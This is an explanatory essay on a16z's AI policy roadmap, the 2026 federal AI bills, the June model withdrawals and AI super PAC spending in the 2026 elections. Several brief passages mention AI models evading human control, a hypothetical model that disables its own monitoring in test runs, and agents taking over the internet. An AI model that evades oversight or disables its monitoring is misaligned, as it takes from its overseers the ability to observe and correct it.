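The firm published its own plan that December. The nine pillars of a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* are:

1. punishing harmful uses
2. protecting children
3. guarding against catastrophic cyber and national security risks
4. a national standard for transparency
5. a division of powers between Washington and the states
6. training for workers and students
7. infrastructure
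8. research
9. the use of AI in government services

Some of this would impose duties on companies. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. Providers would have to give parents of older minors control over settings and hours of use, tell those minors that the AI is not a human or a licensed professional, and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

The third pillar contains the biggest change from 2023. The firm suggests that a technical federal office should test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological or nuclear attacks and "the ability to evade human control". Testing for evasion does not require believing that a machine wants anything, but it does assume that AI poses risks that a toaster does not, and Andreessen's essay had compared AI to toasters.

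The fourth pillar asks much less of developers. They would disclose:

- who built the model
- when they released it and what period its training data covers
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- the languages it supports
- its terms of service or licence

The firm compares this to a nutrition label. It argues that longer disclosures burden startups more than they help consumers, and that the Constitution limits what a government can force companies to say. Both concerns are reasonable, but none of the five items would show whether a model is dangerous.

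If the federal office tested a new model and found that it disabled its own monitoring in one run out of fifty, the roadmap would still require the developer to publish the model's languages and release date, but not to publish the test result, fix the fault or delay the release. The firm says policy should respond to evidence, so Congress could act on such a finding later. But in the 2026 podcast, Perault said the firm would regard it as licensing if developers had to reach a certain score on a federal benchmark before release. He objected even to voluntary certification that carried some protection from lawsuits, because startups might struggle to qualify and large companies would get the benefit.

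Perault preferred a range of affordable benchmarks, with customers deciding which models they trust. That could work well for a hospital choosing software, but it does little to protect people who never chose the model, such as the victims of an attack that somebody used it to plan.

In its roadmap, a16z concedes that AI could let people with few skills launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but argues that AI adds no net new risk because defenders get better too. The two effects may not cancel out, because an attacker can use a new model the day it appears, while a small water company may take years to replace its old software.

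### What the states would keep

Under the fifth pillar, Congress would regulate how companies develop models and the states would regulate harmful uses. If a swindler cloned a grandson's voice to get money from his grandmother, her state could prosecute, and it could also pass a law specifically against voice-cloning fraud. But federal law would override a state law requiring developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, such as California's SB 53.

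Many cases involve both how a model is used and how it was developed. The roadmap preserves negligence claims in state courts, a retreat from the "zero liability at the model layer" that Midha wanted in 2024. A jury might find a developer negligent for training a chatbot without teaching it to refuse requests for suicide methods. The harm would have come from use, but the verdict would give every developer a reason to change how it trains its next model. State courts could then gradually regulate model development, even though the state's legislature could not do so openly.

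### The bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill on June 4, 2026. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but would not affect state laws on how AI is used, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the bill would cancel a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal version.

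This is close to the division of powers a16z had asked for, but it includes duties the firm did not want. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A few months earlier, McCune had said that Democrats wanted a safety framework like SB 53's in any federal law, and Perault had listed that among the things the firm would "strongly oppose".

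By September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a stricter bill, which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model's release, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays these terms from Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides. The senators had not published the bill's text. The power to block releases would count as licensing under Perault's definition.

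| Proposal | State laws it would block | What developers would owe instead |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | Nothing new |
| a16z roadmap, December 2025 | Laws on model development | Five basic disclosures |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Published safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, exact scope unpublished | A duty to prevent catastrophic risks, with federal power to block release |

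Neither draft had become law by early December. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, says that members of the incoming Congress showed an appetite for heavier regulation after the November elections, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A strict national law therefore looks unlikely for now, and so does preemption with little in return. If neither passes, the state laws stay in force.

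### Fifty laws or one

Perault argues that a patchwork of state laws is hardest on startups. A large platform can assign a few of its hundreds of lawyers to follow state laws. A startup may have no lawyer, and each change the laws require takes engineers away from building its product. In the 2026 podcast, he described warning one of the firm's portfolio companies about a state bill that it had not known existed and that would have "essentially put them out of business".

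By Perault's count, states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, enacted around 200, and took up about 1,500 more in the next session. Some were alarming. An early draft of a Tennessee bill would have made using AI for work that requires a professional licence a Class A felony, the same class as first-degree murder, but legislators later softened it.

But most of these bills are not the kind the firm wants Congress to override. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who shares the firm's view of state power, said on a16z's podcast that the vast majority were narrow and dealt with local concerns. Under the roadmap, states could still pass them. Tennessee's felony bill was about how AI is used, as are most rules on chatbots for children. A startup would still have to keep up with 50 legislatures. It would be free of state laws on model development, but the best known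 of those, SB 53, already exempts most startups from its main requirements.

A better argument is that one state's AI rules can affect people in other states who had no say in them. No developer will train a separate frontier model for each state, so a California rule on training in practice also governs the models used in Montana. Frazier compared this to letting California redesign the engine of every car. Perault added that Democrats who welcome California's rules would feel differently if Texas and Florida set the national standard. The Constitution already offers some protection, because the Supreme Court's *Pike* test lets judges strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The firm wants judges to have better data for that comparison, which could lead them to uphold some laws as well as strike down others.

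Opponents worry that Congress will cancel the state laws and put little in their place. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption in the House draft a "generational mistake" that would make federal law a maximum standard instead of a minimum, leaving states unable to respond to dangers it had missed. a16z can answer that fraud, negligence and civil rights laws would still apply, but those laws mostly work after somebody has been hurt, and new federal rules could take a long time to arrive. McCune said in the same 2026 podcast that he and his colleagues think about legislation in "10-year chunks", and the 2025 moratorium would have left the gap open for ten years.

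The patchwork argument supports a single standard of any strictness, since a demanding federal law would end the patchwork as completely as a weak one. The firm had already said it would oppose safety frameworks in a federal law, so it evidently cares about what the rules require at least as much as about how many governments write them.

### The June controls

While Congress was debating, the administration changed course. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order setting up voluntary government testing of new frontier models. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that he postponed it after Sacks warned him that voluntary vetting would become a licensing regime in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory. Perault had made much the same argument on the firm's podcast. Trump still signed the order in early June.

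Within days the government went much further, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). Officials used export controls, which barred foreign nationals from the models even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, Coinlive reported. The government later allowed access for about 100 named American companies and agencies. It also pressed OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the administration approved, according to PYMNTS.

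*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier AI companies told Politico this was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Their complaint is understandable, because a licensing law would normally set out what a company must prove, how long officials have to decide and where to appeal. In *28 June 2026*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) described unqualified officials banning and unbanning products "with no process or transparency". He mocked the safety campaigners who had asked for restrictions and then disliked the ones they got, and he also blamed the technology figures who had told people to vote for Trump. A list of 100 approved customers is unlikely to help Little Tech either, since few startups are likely to be on it.

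a16z can fairly point out that its roadmap had asked for technical testing and decisions based on evidence, and the government supplied neither in any visible form. But the roadmap had no procedure for holding back a model that failed its tests. Officials who thought a model was dangerous would still have had to reach for whatever power they had, and export controls were available. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had overreacted to safety concerns it should have seen coming.

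Sacks objected publicly, writing that the country would abandon Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", Axios reported. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, accused Andreessen and Horowitz of staying silent while Trump did what they had warned Biden would do, and concluded that they had wanted access to power all along. Their silence is weak evidence of motive, since people with influence often use it privately. Andreessen did keep criticising regulation in general. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation at the think tank CSIS that the firm posted on June 29, he named regulation among the main barriers to AI's benefits.

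He had also published a long post about AI regulation in mid-June, and readers disagreed about what it meant. *A16z's Marc Andreessen Defends Targeted AI Regulation As US Tightens Controls* (2026), a Metaverse Post article, took it as sincerely distinguishing stifling bureaucracy from useful rules, such as basic safety standards and protection against fraud. Coinlive described it as satire in two voices, one mocking regulators who would have banned the horse-drawn carriage and the other praising the huge compliance industry that regulation would create. Satire seems more likely, given the exaggeration in both halves. Even if the post was sincere, Andreessen was mostly repeating the firm's usual preference for rules against harmful uses.

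### The September pact

In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks. Gioino (2026) reported that Senate Democrats blamed the administration's improvised approach for driving American companies to cheaper Chinese models. The Democrats were using an argument a16z often makes, that bad policy helps China, to criticize the president its founders had endorsed.

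The next challenge came from within the industry in September, when the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for AI development to slow down. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither Andreessen nor the firm is known to have replied publicly. An obvious reply, drawn from his 2023 essay, is that the leading companies would gain from rules that froze their lead. ABC News reported that some critics suspected self-interest because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Self-interest is a better explanation for supporting a slowdown that binds everyone than a voluntary one, which would give rivals time to catch up.

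Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 29 he brought technology leaders to the White House to sign a 308-word voluntary safety pact, which he called "almost a constitution". Advanced laboratories agreed to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the pact was no substitute for "hard law". The following week, panellists at an investment event that a16z had helped organise in San Francisco praised the government's support for the industry, though the administration had still not explained how the pact would prevent harm.

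## Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz promised to back or oppose politicians based on how they treated startups. They began doing so on a large scale in August 2025, a few weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. Fortune (2025) reported that their firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with $100 million. Before the launch, a16z's Collin McCune held talks with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to The Washington Times.

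Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have to name their donors, but many work alongside "dark money" groups, usually nonprofits, that don't have to. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of both to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*.

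### The model from crypto

The founders had already seen the method work for cryptocurrency. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, raised a huge fund before the 2024 elections. It gave money to friendly candidates in both parties and used the rest to punish a few who wanted stricter rules (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

The method relies on fear. A $100 million fund divided equally among the 535 members of Congress would come to about $187,000 each, too little to frighten anyone. But if the fund spends $10 million on defeating one member, the other 534 have to wonder who is next, and the fund still has $90 million. Fairshake's main example was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who lost his seat in 2024. Fairshake claimed credit almost immediately. The deterrent effect depends more on other politicians believing that its ads beat him than on whether they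 did.

Leading the Future openly copied this approach. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, was one of the two people running the group at its launch. The other, Zac Moffatt, headed a Republican digital firm. The group said it would oppose candidates who stood in the way of AI's growth and warned that China might otherwise dominate the technology. Its main demand is federal preemption of state AI laws.

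### Donors and committees

Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. These gifts appear in the group's filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* compiles. The whole network had raised $80.8 million by early December, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Four people therefore supplied about 93% of the money, with 62% coming from a16z's two founders.

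The alliance with Brockman fits badly with both the firm's claim to speak for Little Tech and Andreessen's theory of regulatory capture, since the president of a leading laboratory was paying to prevent regulation.

The lead committee passes money to three others, which spend it on candidates:

| Committee | Role | Spending on federal races |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Supports and opposes Democrats | $18.7 million |
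| American Mission | Supports Republicans | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Supports candidates who favour data centres | $2.5 million |

The network has a separate committee for each party, so it can tell different voters different things. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes a Think Big ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another ad that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission paid about $372,000 to air Gober's ad before his primary, which he won, and that the ad did not explicitly mention AI, only technology investment that would help "defeat China". A victory won with ads like these is weak evidence that voters want light regulation of AI, though it may earn the network the winner's goodwill.

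In April the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $60 million more than the super PACs have reported to the FEC. Much of the difference may be in Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explains that the nonprofit runs issue ads and does not have to disclose its donors. The super PACs' reports on the last weeks of the campaign were due on December 3, so the totals may still change.

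Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the allegation from The Intercept's reporting and adds that the group did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. Disclosure rules exist so that voters can see who pays for a campaign and who gets the money, but if a committee pays a new company that then pays somebody else, its filing may name only the company. However, committees can have ordinary business reasons for paying through a company.

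### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Like California's SB 53, it requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so it is among the state laws a16z most wants Congress to override. When Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, Leading the Future made an example of him. Nearly all the money the network spent opposing candidates in 2026 was spent against Bores.

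Think Big spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger AI safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

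Bores, who wrote an AI law, lost after the industry spent millions against him, but his loss alone doesn't show that the attack worked. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, so on balance the AI money favoured Bores by about $7 million. The attack could have decided the race only if each dollar spent on it moved far more votes than a dollar spent praising him. That is possible, but nobody knows how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race.

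The opposite claim, that the attack helped Bores, is no easier to prove. The day before the vote, Piper argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) that the crypto playbook doesn't work for AI. Bores had gained support after the attacks began, but candidates often do as voters get to know them, and Public First was advertising for him. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, and inferred that the group knew it was not responsible. But the group may have seen little to celebrate in Lasher's victory.

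Lasher's position on AI matters more for the campaign's purpose than why Bores lost. The attack was meant to make supporting AI regulation look politically dangerous, but Lasher also supported it and won the seat. The crypto industry had an advantage because most voters have no strong opinion about crypto and a candidate gains little by defying the industry. Bores was able to use the attacks in his campaign, and he said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

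After the Bores race, a state legislator thinking of writing a bill like the RAISE Act knows that it could bring $8 million of attack ads, and few could count on $15 million in support. This did not deter Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PAC money, won a seat in the state Senate and said he would keep working on AI policy. It is unknown how many people the Bores race deterred, because legislators who quietly decide not to introduce a bill leave no such record.

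### The general election

The network was much more cautious in the autumn. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

By election day Leading the Future had spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. "Mostly on safe seats" fits the number of races better than the amount spent, because more than half of the money went to two Republicans who lost. The network spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina and $590,428 on Aaron Flint, who was running for the House in Montana.

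The South Carolina Senate race may have looked safe when the spending began, but Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counts Graham's defeat among the most shocking Senate results of the night. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads that called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about President Trump's data centres than about the cost of living. Shortly before the vote, Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026) found that Graham had received over three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate. Rouhandeh attributed this to the industry's need for allies, since she was not an outstanding champion of AI.

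Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, concludes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election race it entered. The third loss was Laurie Buckhout's, in a House race in North Carolina. Gage also lists a victory outside the safe seats, by the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz, whose Republican opponent had the backing of Public First. The conclusion therefore holds only if that race is not counted as competitive.

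These candidates were mostly Republicans running in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so their results do not by themselves show that AI money has become a liability. The largest Republican funds, which have no special connection to AI, did just as badly. SLF PAC, which supports Republicans in Senate races, spent $345.1 million in the races called by mid-November, and only 3% of that backed winners, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*. The figure for its House counterpart, CLF, was 4%. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were "AI boosters", but that means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters.

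Results for Public First, which wanted stricter AI rules, also followed party lines. The Democrats it supported won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who will represent California's 11th District in Congress. Most of the Republicans it supported lost. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI regulation, those Republicans should have done better.

Voters rejected the industry's side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But disliking data centres is different from supporting a law like the RAISE Act. A voter angry about electricity bills may have no view on whether a developer should publish a safety plan. The election was bad for the industry's reputation, but the results don't show whether voters support the rules that a16z has spent three years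 opposing.

### Who outspent whom

Published totals for AI spending in the elections differ. Gage gives $72.3 million as of November 6, using Transformer's tracker. Stan gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using White's tracker. The figures date from almost the same day, so timing explains little of the $6.7 million gap.

The trackers' totals differ partly because each tracker decides which committees count as AI groups. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says it follows a "curated set" of committees with known ties to the industry. The trackers can also differ over a single candidate. Gage found $3.2 million for Graham in Transformer's data when press reports already put the figure at $4.8 million, which accounts for $1.6 million of the gap. Citation Needed later put her total at $5.2 million.

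Both counts leave out money that never went to a candidate's race. Campaign Legal Center reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to the industry's super PACs and dark money groups before the election. That total includes gifts to nonprofits and money the groups had not yet spent, so it is not directly comparable with the $72.3 million in campaign ads.

In Gage's breakdown, groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million on the races, while the a16z side, the best-funded effort to prevent AI regulation, spent $27.9 million. The gap was probably smaller, because Citation Needed later put Leading the Future's spending alone at $37.6 million. If the pro-regulation groups' total stayed the same, the gap would fall from $16.5 million to less than $7 million.

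The $44.4 million also came from more than one source, including Public First and populist groups such as Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include teachers' unions and people who work in AI. Public First's largest known backer is Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation, WYSU (2026) reported. The company stipulated that its money could not go to elections, according to Sledge. But a gift that pays for a group's policy work can free other donors' money for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network himself.

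People from rival AI companies and their investors provided most of the money for the contest in New York's 12th District. Andreessen could call Anthropic the self-interested "bootlegger" in that contest, but the label applies equally to his own side.

### Rival accounts and the next election

Leading the Future describes its work as a long-term investment. In July its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the money would help it build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By that standard, spending on safe seats makes sense, because members who win easily are sure to be in office for a vote on federal preemption, and their votes count as much as anyone else's. The network's support for dozens of candidates in both parties included $10.6 million for Democrats, whose votes any compromise in the Senate would need.

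White calls this the "back the winners" strategy in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), and thinks it mostly inflates a group's win record. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat whose earlier defeat had made Fairshake's reputation, won back a Senate seat despite $64 million of crypto spending against him. White argues that the industry's power in Congress came largely from fear, and that members now have less reason to fear it.

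The two accounts measure different things. The network may well have gained allies in Congress, but that will become clear only when members vote on AI bills. It did much less to frighten its opponents. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", which is too strong given how many of the Republicans it backed lost the same night. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, where Brockman is president, gave a more telling verdict. He said in October, before the election, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

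Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million. It has said it is "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 "will show who actually cares". Public First is also staying in politics, and Guardrails Alliance wants to make the industry's money "politically toxic". If Guardrails Alliance succeeds, a candidate in Graham's position would have good reason to ask Leading the Future to spend its money elsewhere.
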